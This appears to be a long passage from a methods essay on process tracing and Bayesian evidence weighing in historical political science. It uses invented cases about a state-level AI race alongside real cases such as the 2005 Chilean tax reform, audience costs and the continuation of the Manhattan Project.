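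Patterns usually provide only straw-in-the-wind tests. If a government's analysts wrote forty reports on a rival's chips and two on its intentions, the reason may be that leaders wanted a lead, or that chips are easier to count than intentions. A researcher can improve such a test by choosing what to count. Beach and Pedersen consider a claim that the European Commission gains influence in negotiations because it is better informed than governments. Counting its civil servants is a weak test, because many of them may be translators. Counting the study papers in its archives and comparing the total with those in national archives tests the claim much more directly.

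The order of events makes a good hoop test because a cause cannot come after its effect. Finding the expected order rarely proves much, since several explanations usually fit it.

A trace can be smoking-gun evidence that an event happened without showing the motive behind it. A draft inspection agreement in the files proves that somebody drafted one, but not whether the leaders hoped the rival would accept it or wanted to look reasonable when the rival refused. A claim that an event happened can also fail a hoop test because a trace is missing, provided the event had to leave one, as a transfer of public money normally would.

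Accounts come closest to showing how leaders ranked the possible outcomes, so most smoking guns about motive are accounts. They are also easy to explain away. Van Evera describes the German "war council" of December 1912, a meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders that historians uncovered only in the 1960s. Historians of the Fischer school see it as a sign of a plot among the German elite to start a major war. Some critics reply that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. The two sides disagree about how likely he was to talk that way without a plot. The record of the meeting can't settle that, but other records of how he talked might.

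### One minute, several rivals

A test's strength depends on the rival explanation as well as the evidence. The February minute nearly rules out deadlock, in which leaders would refuse a pause even if both sides kept it.

The same minute provides almost as little evidence against the prisoner's dilemma as an offer to sign a binding treaty would, because the leaders may have assumed that their own state would be inspected too. The minute as it stands therefore rules out only part of the racing hypothesis.

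The minute would count against the version of the domestic-interests hypothesis in which the leaders themselves were doing favours for AI firms, but not against the version in which an agency had misled sincere leaders about the rival. If the leaders were doing such favours, their private willingness to stop would be hard to explain.

Sherry Zaks, whose work informs the exercises in *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), argues that a researcher also has to ask how the hypotheses are related. If two are mutually exclusive, accepting one means rejecting the other. If they are coincident, each cause contributes independently to the outcome, and evidence for one does not test the other. Racing and assurance are exclusive for a single leader at a single moment, because that leader ranks having a lead either above or below mutual restraint. But mistrust and lobbying can both push a government towards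 the same decision, so even a perfect smoking gun for assurance might leave lobbying as part of the explanation.

### Boxes and degrees

Van Evera wrote that certainty and uniqueness are matters of degree, so the lines between the four tests are not sharp. Collier uses a suspect in "Silver Blaze" to show how easily a clue can shift from one test to another. The suspect seems too timid to have struck a savage blow. If timid people never do such things, he fails a hoop test and Holmes can clear him, but if they seldom do, his timidity is only a straw in the wind. A researcher who labels something a hoop test is making a similar judgement, and readers may not notice it unless the researcher explains it.

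Mahoney defends the categories by tying them to necessary and sufficient conditions. Passing a hoop test is necessary for a hypothesis to be true, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. He treats these conditions as benchmarks that real tests may not meet. When the generalisation behind a test holds only most of the time, the test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test, although passing several of these can together strongly support a hypothesis.

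The best tests can rest on generalisations that are close to platitudes. For example, nobody reacts to a programme they have never heard of or suspected, and a hoop test based on this is strong because the point is so obvious. Few generalisations about leaders' motives are as reliable, so on a strict reading most tests that separate racing from assurance would be straw-in-the-wind tests.

Barrenechea and Mahoney (2019), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing*, keep the names of the four tests but treat the tests as zones in a continuous space. A researcher starts with a set of possible worlds, the different ways things might have happened, and removes those that do not fit the evidence. A test's position in the space depends on how much the evidence changes the sets of worlds.

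To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher considers 100 equally plausible worlds. The assurance model is true in 50 of them and the racing model in the other 50.

| Evidence | Assurance worlds with it | Racing worlds with it | Assurance share if found | Assurance share if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials asked whether the rival could cheat unseen | 48 | 30 | 62% | 9% |
| A secret minute says "we would stop if they stopped" | 10 | 1 | 91% | 45% |

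Finding that officials asked about cheating leaves 48 assurance worlds and 30 racing worlds, so the probability of assurance rises only from 50% to 62%. Finding that they never asked leaves 2 assurance worlds and 20 racing worlds, and the probability falls to 9%. This is the pattern expected of a hoop test, while the minute fits the pattern of a smoking gun. But if 5 racing worlds contained the minute instead of 1, finding it would raise the probability of assurance only to 67%. There is no obvious point between 1 and 5 at which the minute stops being a smoking gun.

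Counting worlds this way gives the same answers as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Barrenechea and Mahoney call the two approaches "two sides of the same coin". In their version, the names of the tests are a convenient shorthand. A researcher must still judge how often leaders who wanted to race would have produced such a minute, a frequency that no archive records. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity* (2026) makes the extra weight of a smoking gun an explicit assumption, which a researcher can change to see whether the conclusion changes.

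## Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule lets a researcher replace the names of the four tests with numbers. It starts from the prior odds, meaning how likely one hypothesis seems compared with another before the new evidence arrives. The researcher multiplies these by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

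posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a historian thinks the assurance and racing hypotheses are equally likely for some government, then finds evidence that is three times as probable under assurance. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of assurance, which is a probability of 75% if no other hypothesis is possible.

The formula comes from applying the ordinary version of Bayes' rule twice, once for each model. The probability of assurance given evidence E is P(assurance) × P(E | assurance) / P(E), where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of racing given E has the same form, so dividing one by the other removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which hardly anyone could estimate.

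### Imagining each world

In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) advise researchers judging a likelihood ratio to "mentally inhabit the world" of each hypothesis and ask how surprising the evidence would be there. Suppose a cabinet commissions a study of how to inspect a rival's computing centres. Under the assurance hypothesis, the leaders would stop if the rival did, and a historian might give the study a probability of 0.6. Under the racing hypothesis, they want the lead regardless, but might still commission the study to have an answer ready for worried allies, so the probability is perhaps 0.2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, meaning the study is three times as likely under assurance as under racing. A historian who checked only whether the study fits the assurance hypothesis would not learn how strongly it favours assurance over racing.

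If a former adviser tells an interviewer that the president would have stopped if the rival had, the evidence is only that the adviser said so. An adviser to a president who wanted the lead might say the same thing to make the administration look reasonable. Beach and Pedersen recommend judging a statement's accuracy as a separate step, but Fairfield and Charman object that accuracy depends on which hypothesis is true. The adviser's claim is true under the assurance model and false under the racing model, so the researcher has to estimate how likely the adviser was to make it under each.

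### The tests in numbers

The table gives invented probabilities for a hoop test and a smoking-gun test of assurance against racing.

| Test | Probability under assurance | Probability under racing | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |

When evidence is absent, the ratio uses the probabilities of not finding it. That ratio is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, for the hoop test and 0.7 / 0.98, or about 0.71, for the smoking-gun test. Starting from even odds, passing the hoop test raises the probability of assurance to 66%, and failing it lowers the probability to 9%. For the smoking-gun test, the corresponding figures are 94% and 42%. These results are much like those from the count of possible worlds. They are valid only if the researcher knows whether the evidence exists, and classified files often make that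 impossible.

Multiplying many likelihood ratios is awkward, so Fairfield and Charman use I. J. Good's logarithmic scale, which lets the researcher add weights of evidence instead. The weight, in decibels (dB), is 10 × log10 of the likelihood ratio. Here, positive weights favour assurance and negative weights favour racing. Passing the hoop test adds 2.8 dB, and failing it subtracts 10 dB. Finding the smoking gun adds 11.8 dB, and not finding it subtracts 1.5 dB.

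I. J. Good thought one decibel, roughly the step from even odds to 5 to 4, was the smallest difference in belief that anyone could reliably judge. Fairfield and Charman suggest that decisive evidence needs about 30 dB, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which they compare to the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. By this standard the invented smoking gun is far from decisive. So is Bennett's illustrative one, whose probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 give only 6 dB.

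To reach 30 dB, a secret minute with a probability of 0.3 under assurance would need a probability of 0.0003 under racing. The researcher would have to believe that leaders who wanted a lead would produce such a minute only 3 times in 10,000, and historians have far fewer than 10,000 cabinets to learn from.

### A small file

Suppose a historian of the computing-centre decision starts with even odds and has three pieces of evidence. Intelligence agencies received slightly more questions about the rival's intentions than about its capabilities, which is 1.3 times as probable under assurance as under racing. A private diary records the president saying that an inspected pause would be acceptable, which is four times as probable under assurance. But the cabinet did not answer a quiet offer of talks from the rival, and this is three times as probable under racing, so its likelihood ratio (assurance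 to racing) is 1/3.

The weights are 1.1, 6.0 and −4.8 dB, which sum to about 2.4 dB. The posterior odds are about 1.7 to 1, or a 63% probability of assurance. The next table shows what happens if the historian changes one or two of the numbers.

| Assumptions | Posterior odds | Probability of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Prior odds of 1 to 4 | 0.43 to 1 | 30% |
| Prior odds of 4 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
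| Diary ratio of 2 | 0.87 to 1 | 46% |
| Diary ratio of 8 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| Diary ratio of 2 and unanswered-offer ratio of 1/6 | 0.43 to 1 | 30% |

Halving a ratio subtracts 3 dB, and the total is only 2.4 dB, so halving any one of the three ratios would reverse the historian's conclusion. A colleague who found the diary a little less candid would halve its ratio and reach the opposite conclusion. A single piece of evidence worth 30 dB would turn prior odds of 1 to 4 into 250 to 1, and if its ratio were overstated tenfold, the correct odds would still be 25 to 1.

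The choice of priors is also hard to defend. Fairfield and Charman accept several approaches. Researchers can choose priors that reflect what they already know, give every hypothesis the same prior, or repeat the calculation with several sets of priors. They can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. For AI decisions, the last approach seems the most honest, because readers who already think states are in a prisoner's dilemma will have very different priors from readers who think the game is a stag hunt.

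### Five officials, one talking point

Suppose five officials each tell a reporter, "We only want to avoid falling behind", and a historian thinks this remark is twice as likely under assurance as under racing. If the officials spoke independently, their remarks together are 32 times as likely under assurance (2 to the fifth power, or 15 dB), which raises its probability from 50% to 97%. But if the press office gave all five the same line, the last four interviews add almost no evidence.

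The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1 and H). The researcher has to ask how likely the second official was to say it given that the first already had. If every later official was certain to repeat the line under either hypothesis, each later ratio is 1, the total stays at 2, and the probability of assurance is 67%. If each later official had a 0.9 chance of repeating it under assurance and a 0.8 chance under racing, each multiplies the total by 1.125. The total is then about 3.2, or 5 dB, and the probability of assurance is 76%.

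Evidence can be dependent in this sense even if one piece did not cause the other. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an urn with two red marbles and one black. Someone draws a marble without looking at it, then draws a second, which is black. The first marble must be red, although the second draw could not have changed its colour. Similarly, if a researcher hears a story from an official in December and then finds it in a newspaper from May, the newspaper story is less surprising than it would otherwise have been, since the official may have read it there.

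Repetition can even be evidence against what officials say. Five officials who honestly remembered the same cabinet debate would probably describe it in different words, whereas officials coached by a press office would use the same words. Identical wording may therefore favour the domestic-interests hypothesis if the press office belongs to a ministry that wants money.

Entering the same fact twice is a simpler error. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, a supplement to a later article, Fairfield and Charman (2018) show that "X and X" is logically the same as X, so a second copy leaves the posterior unchanged. An analyst who gets a higher posterior from the second copy has forgotten to condition on the first. The order in which researchers analyse the evidence should not affect the answer either, so repeating the calculation in a different order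 is a useful check.

### When two motives operate

The odds formula is easiest to use when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive, but "The government wanted a lead" and "AI firms lobbied for the centre" could both be true. Fairfield and Charman suggest splitting such a pair into five grades, from predominantly one motive to predominantly the other, with an equal mixture in the middle. They admit it is hard to say where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins.

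In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) take a better approach by specifying how the causes work together. One of their examples concerns greed and grievance as explanations of rebellion. In one compound hypothesis, each makes rebellion more likely on its own. In another, greedy leaders can start a rebellion only when their followers have serious grievances. These hypotheses involve the same two causes but are incompatible.

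For the computing centre, a researcher could define the hypotheses by what would have happened without each motive. If the researcher sets aside the assurance hypothesis and assumes that only the wish for a lead and the firms' lobbying could have produced the centre, there are four possibilities. The table lists them, with invented probabilities for two pieces of evidence. One is that the cabinet rejected the plan in January and approved it in March after heavy lobbying, having learned nothing new about the rival. The other is a private note in which the president calls the centre a waste of money unless it keeps the country ahead.

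| Hypothesis | Built without the wish for a lead? | Built without lobbying? | Cabinet's reversal | President's note | Posterior from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wish for a lead was needed | No | Yes | 0.02 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Only lobbying was needed | Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Both were needed | No | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 84% |
| Either was enough | Yes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |

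The cabinet's reversal is as likely if only lobbying was needed as if both motives were, and the note is as likely if only the wish for a lead was needed. Together, though, they strongly favour the hypothesis that both were needed. (The calculation treats the two pieces as independent under each hypothesis.)

A researcher could invent a complicated story to fit every document, so Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with simple hypotheses and giving more elaborate ones lower priors. If the two single-motive hypotheses get priors of 40% each and the other two get 10% each, the probability that both motives were needed falls from 84% to 59%. It is still the leading explanation, but a careful reader would want more evidence.

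### Rivals defined as "not H"

Many analysts compare a hypothesis H only with "not H". Fairfield and Charman use the example of a glove found at a murder scene to show why this is a problem. If the only other suspect is the glove owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove is weak evidence against its owner. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is much stronger evidence. A detective needs to know who else might be guilty to judge how likely the glove would be if its owner were innocent.

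The same problem affects the smoking-gun minute, which had a probability of 0.3 under assurance and 0.02 under racing. If the only other explanation is that an agency misled sincere leaders about the rival state, the minute has a probability of 0.3 under that explanation too. If racing and this explanation are equally likely, the probability of the minute under "not assurance" is the average of 0.02 and 0.3, which is 0.16, and the ratio falls from 15 to 1.9. If racing is nine times as likely, the ratio is about 6. A single figure for "not assurance" would therefore depend on an unstated judgement about which of the two explanations was more plausible to begin with.

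Lumping rival explanations together can also distort the priors. Bennett discusses Nina Tannenwald's research on why states have not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War, which compares three explanations: a moral taboo, deterrence, and the weapons' lack of military usefulness. He calls the three about equally plausible at first glance, but then gives the taboo 40% and the other two 60% between them. Fairfield and Charman point out that equal plausibility would mean a third each. They add that a researcher who thinks of a new explanation halfway through should reassign the priors and start again.

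### A Chilean tax reform

Fairfield and Charman illustrate the method with a case from Fairfield's own research. In 2005, Chile abolished a tax break for shareholders in the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had long defended the tax break, but voted to end it. During that year's presidential campaign, the right's candidate, Lavín, had blamed the government for inequality. President Lagos replied by challenging the opposition to agree to scrap the tax break within 24 hours. Fairfield argues that the right gave way because it feared losing votes after this appeal.

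The analysis compares Fairfield's explanation with three rivals. Chile's stable institutions may have encouraged the parties to compromise. The right's wealthy supporters may have stopped caring, since many had sold the shares that qualified. Or the right may have followed the median voter, whose views are in the middle of the range of opinion, and would have done so without the appeal. The table gives the weights in favour of her explanation, in decibels, calculated from the probabilities in Fairfield and Charman's appendix.

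| Evidence | Against institutions | Against wealthy supporters' indifference | Against the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments dropped the reform because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance official credited the appeal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business failed between 2001 and 2005 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
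| Lavín's advisers compared the bill to an electoral trap of 1999 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

The adviser's remark is strong evidence against the institutional explanation but no evidence against the median-voter explanation, which also predicts that legislators will worry about votes. Even if Fairfield is right, the deputy's admission has a probability of only 5%, because politicians seldom admit to such embarrassing things. It is still strong evidence because a deputy would have had far less reason to invent it if votes had nothing to do with the decision.

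One of the priors represents a very sceptical reader and puts Fairfield's explanation 50 dB behind each rival. Even then, the 115 dB of evidence leaves it 65 dB ahead of the median-voter explanation, or odds of more than 3 million to 1. However, the totals depend heavily on how Fairfield and Charman chose the weights. They first estimated the probability of each piece of evidence under the explanation that fitted it best, then judged how many decibels separated that explanation from the others. They used 30 dB for evidence that discriminated strongly, and half of the 18 weights in the table are exactly 30 dB.

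Fairfield and Charman conclude that a reader could remain unconvinced only by starting with extremely strong doubts, by thinking the evidence much weaker than they do, or both. For example, if every probability below 1% were 50 times higher, the total weight of evidence against the median-voter explanation would fall from 115 to about 47 dB. A reader who began with even odds would still be convinced, but the very sceptical reader would give Fairfield's explanation a probability of about 34%.

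Fairfield and Charman's main caveat is that researchers cannot specify the probabilities unambiguously. A physicist can often calculate how likely an instrument is to give a certain reading, but nobody has a similar theory of what deputies say in interviews. They call one of their own figures somewhat arbitrary, and argue that giving a range instead of a number just makes the ends of the range arbitrary. They also report that a day or two of intensive training is not enough to learn the method, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better. Their appendix on this one reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

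The Chilean case was also unusually well documented. Fairfield had conducted 216 interviews, including several with Lagos, and knew many of the informants well enough to judge their candour. A researcher studying a recent AI decision is unlikely to have such access, and should expect many more pieces of evidence with a weight of 3 dB than of 30 dB.

Fairfield and Charman think explicit numbers are most useful for locating disagreements. Two historians who reach different conclusions about the computing centre might find that they agree on every ratio except the one for the president's diary. They could then look into whether the president wrote the diary for publication, instead of arguing about great-power politics.

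### Learning from many cases

In 2015, Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a different Bayesian approach that combines statistical data from many cases with simple clues from within some of them. Their model sorts cases into four hidden types according to how each would respond to a cause. If the cause is mistrust of a rival and the outcome is racing, a "destined" government would race with or without mistrust, and a "beneficial" one would race only with it (the labels come from medicine and don't imply approval). A "chronic" government would not race either way, and an "adverse" one would race only without mistrust. The destined type roughly matches the racing hypothesis, and the beneficial type roughly matches the assurance hypothesis.

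The model's advantage is that each case can help estimate how common the types are, so researchers can use what they learn about one government when they study another. This advantage is small for AI races because there are so few cases. Fairfield and Charman also object that the types contain no information about mechanisms. A government of the destined type might race because its leaders want a lead or because a ministry wants money. Humphreys and Jacobs treat the strength of each clue as uncertain instead of fixing it, but within a single case only the average of the possible strengths affects the result, so the researcher still has to choose a likelihood.

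### Adam and Bertrand

In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), Sherry Zaks argued that the method's advocates gave too little practical guidance and too few warnings about what could go wrong. Zaks called for a halt to teaching it until someone had shown that social scientists could use it properly. Zaks also argued that requiring mutually exclusive hypotheses suits political science badly, because scholars often claim only that some neglected cause "matters, too".

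Bennett and colleagues reply that such a claim is too vague to test by any method, since it does not specify how the cause matters or how much. They also reject the special rules that Zaks proposed for overlapping hypotheses. Under one of these rules, the chance of not finding a clue when two hypotheses are both true is the product of the chances under each. Suppose the chance is 0.5 under a narrow theory and 0.4 under a broader theory that the narrow one implies. Adding the broader theory adds no information, so the chance should stay at 0.5, but the rule gives 0.2. Bennett and colleagues are right that the ordinary laws of probability already cover overlapping hypotheses, though the calculations are messy.

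The two sides also tried the method on an invented murder in Los Angeles. Bennett and colleagues proposed three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam did the killing. In *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, Zaks (2022) added a piece of evidence, assigned numerical values throughout and started with equal priors.

| Evidence | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both |
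|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Receipts place Bertrand at a restaurant out of the area | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| A voicemail from Bertrand sent the victim to an office near the scene | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Posterior probability | 7.7% | 0.08% | 92.2% |

Zaks found the result alarming. The calculation gives a 92% probability that two men conspired to commit murder, although all the evidence is circumstantial and none of it shows that they had ever met.

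Using numbers does at least make it possible to see where the confidence comes from. The car and the receipts are equally likely whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so only the voicemail favors a conspiracy over Adam acting alone, by a ratio of 0.6 / 0.05, or 12. If Bertrand often sent the victim on such errands, the voicemail might have a probability of 0.3 even if Adam acted alone, and the probability of a conspiracy would fall to 67%. Equal priors also set the initial probability of a conspiracy high, given that it requires two criminals and a plan. If a conspiracy started out only a twentieth as likely as Adam acting alone, the evidence, with its original probabilities, would put it at 37%.

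Zaks also complains that the probability of a piece of evidence often depends on other facts. The receipts would be very surprising if Bertrand was the killer, unless he had lent someone his credit card to create an alibi. Probability theory handles this by averaging over the possibilities. If there was a 10% chance that he arranged an alibi, and a 90% chance that the receipts would then exist, the probability of the receipts if he was the killer rises from 0.005 to about 0.095. The probability that Bertrand acted alone then rises from 0.08% to 1.6%, which hardly changes the verdict. But the averaging required two more guesses, and a real case would need dozens.

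Zaks's strongest point is that the method doesn't stop a researcher from reporting the 92% without checking any of this. The figure also assumes that the list of suspects is complete. Bennett and colleagues answer that no method can make researchers follow its rules, and compare Bayes' rule to a power tool that can help a carpenter or cut off his thumb. That is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not show that trained researchers would give similar scores to the same file. An experiment in which several of them scored it separately would be better evidence than either side's argument.

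Fairfield and Charman have since written a book on the method, which Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, calls the first comprehensive approach to formal Bayesian process tracing. Bennett had defended the method alongside them, so his praise is not independent.

Zaks does see one possible benefit in the exercise, since thinking hard about each world raises questions that a researcher can investigate. In the murder case, a detective should find out how often Bertrand sent the victim on errands.

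## Earlier case studies that tested game models

Political scientists have tested game models against real cases several times, though they have seldom calculated explicitly with Bayes' rule. In studies of rival states, they have examined whether the Cold War grew out of mistaken mistrust and whether leaders fear punishment at home for empty threats. In climate policy, the question is whether governments respond to each other or to interests at home. The American atomic bomb project is also relevant because it continued after its best-known justification no longer applied.

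### Was the Cold War a mistake?

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2007, first published in 2005) is the fullest historical treatment of the assurance hypothesis. In the stag hunt, a government is unsure what its rival will do, and in Kydd's models it is also unsure what the rival wants. The rival may be a security seeker, which would return cooperation, or an expansionist, which would exploit it. Kydd defines trust as the probability a government assigns to its rival being a security seeker. A security-seeking government will cooperate once its trust passes a minimum level.

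If two security seekers mistrust each other and both arm, the spiral is tragic, because both would have preferred restraint. This can happen even when both governments reason correctly. But Kydd's models imply that tragic spirals should be much rarer than justified ones, because governments learn about each other from evidence that is right more often than wrong.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all rivals are expansionist, intelligence reports identify a rival's type correctly 80% of the time, and security seekers hold back. A government that receives an alarming report should put the chance that its rival is expansionist at 80%, so four out of five governments that arm after such a report are right to do so. If only 10% of rivals are expansionist, 69% of the governments that receive an alarming report are facing a security seeker. But with the stag hunt payoffs used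 earlier, a government needs to be only 67% confident that its rival is a security seeker to hold back, so it would not arm in response to the report.

That safeguard fails when leaders think falling behind would be ruinous, a belief that raised the required level of trust to 8/9 in the earlier example. The government with 69% trust would then race, usually against a rival that wanted restraint. Leaders who believe that second place in AI means permanent defeat are in this position, so the claim that tragic spirals are rare may not apply to them.

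For 1945 to 1950, Kydd sides with the traditional account of the Cold War, in which the United States was a security seeker that began with a fair amount of trust and lost it because the Soviet Union gave it good reason to. Revisionist historians see two security seekers who frightened each other. The order of events can help test these accounts. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past an agreed deadline in March 1946, and Moscow pressed Turkey for bases in the Black Sea straits. If American officials became suspicious after such moves, their mistrust at least followed the evidence. They may still have misread that evidence, since a frightened security seeker might also want bases and friendly neighbours.

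The end of the Cold War is a better test, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took steps that would have harmed an expansionist too much to be worth taking. Suppose that withdrawing troops lowers an expansionist's payoff by 4 and a security seeker's by 1, and that gaining the rival's trust raises either one's payoff by 3. Only the security seeker gains overall by withdrawing, so the rival can infer what kind of state it faces. If withdrawing lowered the expansionist's payoff by only 2, both kinds would withdraw and the rival would learn nothing. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A series of such steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans, as Kydd's reassurance model predicts.

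Kydd doesn't offer these histories as strict tests of the models. Almost any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and preferences in the models, so the models serve mainly as a guide to what evidence to look for. Because models this flexible are hard to refute, evidence that fits them also provides less support.

The best objection is that Moscow had good reason to be suspicious of the United States, even if the United States wanted only security, as Kydd argues. In Kydd's models, a stronger state is more likely to be expansionist, and in 1945 the United States was far stronger than any other state and was the only one with the atomic bomb.

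A conclusion about the Cold War as a whole also doesn't settle whether particular negotiations could have produced an agreement. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a case where the parties failed to agree although an available alternative existed that both preferred to no agreement. Two governments can be right to mistrust each other in general and still miss such an opportunity.

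Mistrust of the rival's aims is only one cause of a spiral. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish it from misperception, where a government sees the rival's actions imperfectly, and from misunderstanding, which concerns each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs. During an AI pause, a false report of a secret training run could restart the race between two governments that had judged each other's aims correctly. A researcher would need to find out both what officials thought the rival had done and what they thought it wanted.

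### Looking for audience costs

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a foreign threat and then backing down. In a 1994 article, James Fearon argued that these costs make threats believable, because an opponent who knows a leader would suffer for backing down has more reason to take the threat seriously. The idea became very popular, and *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) looked for evidence of this mechanism in crises after 1945.

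"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) used historical cases to test four assumptions of audience cost theory, which holds that the public punishes leaders who back down from public threats. If the theory is right, leaders should want to lock themselves into their threats, and the public should care about consistency as well as about the policy itself. The public should also punish the broken threat separately from any general concern for national honour, and the opponent should understand that the leader faces this punishment. The main cases were the Suez crisis, the Iran hostage crisis, the war between China and India, and the Cuban missile crisis.

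Snyder and Borghard found hardly any sign of the audience-cost mechanism. Leaders nearly always kept their threats vague, which let them claim later that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant. No dovish public punished a leader just for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but the public in those crises was hawkish before the leader said anything, so it is hard to tell whether voters objected to the broken promise or to the retreat.

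In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them. He argued that leaders avoid making commitments that would limit their options, and that opponents mostly ignore such commitments when leaders do make them.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these two claims are hard to reconcile. It is odd for opponents to ignore public threats if the threats commit a leader, and odd for leaders to work so hard to avoid making them if they don't. Both claims can be true if leaders fear a punishment that foreigners fail to notice, and Snyder and Borghard make a similar argument about authoritarian opponents. Slantchev thinks this would require opponents to be persistently dense. The opponents' own records could help settle the dispute.

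Those records are thin in the cases Slantchev discusses. Trachtenberg argues that British public statements did not move the Russians in the 1878 crisis between the two countries. His evidence is that the Russian ambassador, Shuvalov, advised his government not to let British belligerence provoke it, but this advice does not show what the government in St Petersburg believed. Other evidence in Trachtenberg's article supports the theory. During the 1911 Moroccan crisis, the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

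A deeper problem is that historians can observe punishment only when leaders risk it. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 10 to a leader, that a bluff has a 60% chance of working, and that a leader who is caught loses a. Bluffing is worthwhile if 0.6 × 10 is greater than 0.4 × a, so a must be below 15. A leader who would lose 20 doesn't bluff, so the record shows no punishment, even though fear of it explains what the leader did. A historian who looked only at failed bluffs would find modest punishments and conclude that audience costs are small.

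Fearon's model rests on a counterfactual, since the possibility of punishment can shape a crisis even when no one is punished. Kenneth Schultz made the problem of case selection explicit in 2001 and proposed getting around it by tracing how leaders anticipated the costs. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes the same selection bias in observational studies. In their reply to Trachtenberg, Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu added that leaders would rarely admit that fear of embarrassment at home drove their policy in a crisis.

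These replies are sound, but they make the theory harder to test. If leaders avoid the punishments and hide their motives, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against audience costs. A vague threat is consistent with both accounts, because a leader might keep it vague to avoid punishment at home or to learn more about the opponent before committing. A private discussion of a threat that the leader decided not to make would help distinguish them. A minister's warning that the public would never forgive a retreat would support Fearon's account, while a warning that nobody yet knew what the other side wanted would support Snyder and Borghard's.

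### The atomic bomb after Germany fell out of the race

In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos searched for German nuclear research in Strasbourg, which Allied troops had just taken. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German uranium project. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. British intelligence had reached much the same conclusion months earlier.

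The American project did not slow down. At the end of December 1944, its director, General Leslie Groves, told the army's chief of staff to expect the first bomb around August 1, 1945. Germany surrendered in May, and the first test took place in July.

Fear of a German bomb was the main reason scientists gave for starting work on the atomic bomb. If the officials in charge had wanted only to avoid coming second to Germany, somebody with authority should have at least asked whether to stop once they learned that Germany had given up. The best-known records contain no such proposal. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. He wrote in 1985 that colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped to shorten the war with Japan or worried about their careers. His departure shows that a person could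 sincerely support the project only because of the German threat, but he had no say over whether it continued.

There are at least four explanations for why it did.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officials still feared a German bomb | Groves treated the danger as over only in April 1945, when Allied forces seized most of Germany's uranium | The work went on after April |
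| They wanted the bomb for the war with Japan | A planning committee favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target in May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill discussed using the bomb on Japan in September 1944 | Does not show that they would have started the project for this purpose |
| They wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union | War secretary Henry Stimson's diary for December 31, 1944 argues for keeping the secret until Moscow gave something in return | Concerns sharing the secret, not whether to build the bomb |
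| They had to justify the money | In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt of an investigation if a project costing nearly $2 billion failed | Explains worry about failure better than it explains any decision |

The Japanese explanation has the strongest evidence, because both documents date from before the Strasbourg discovery. Officials already had a further use for the bomb when the German threat disappeared, which counts against the idea that only inertia kept the project going.

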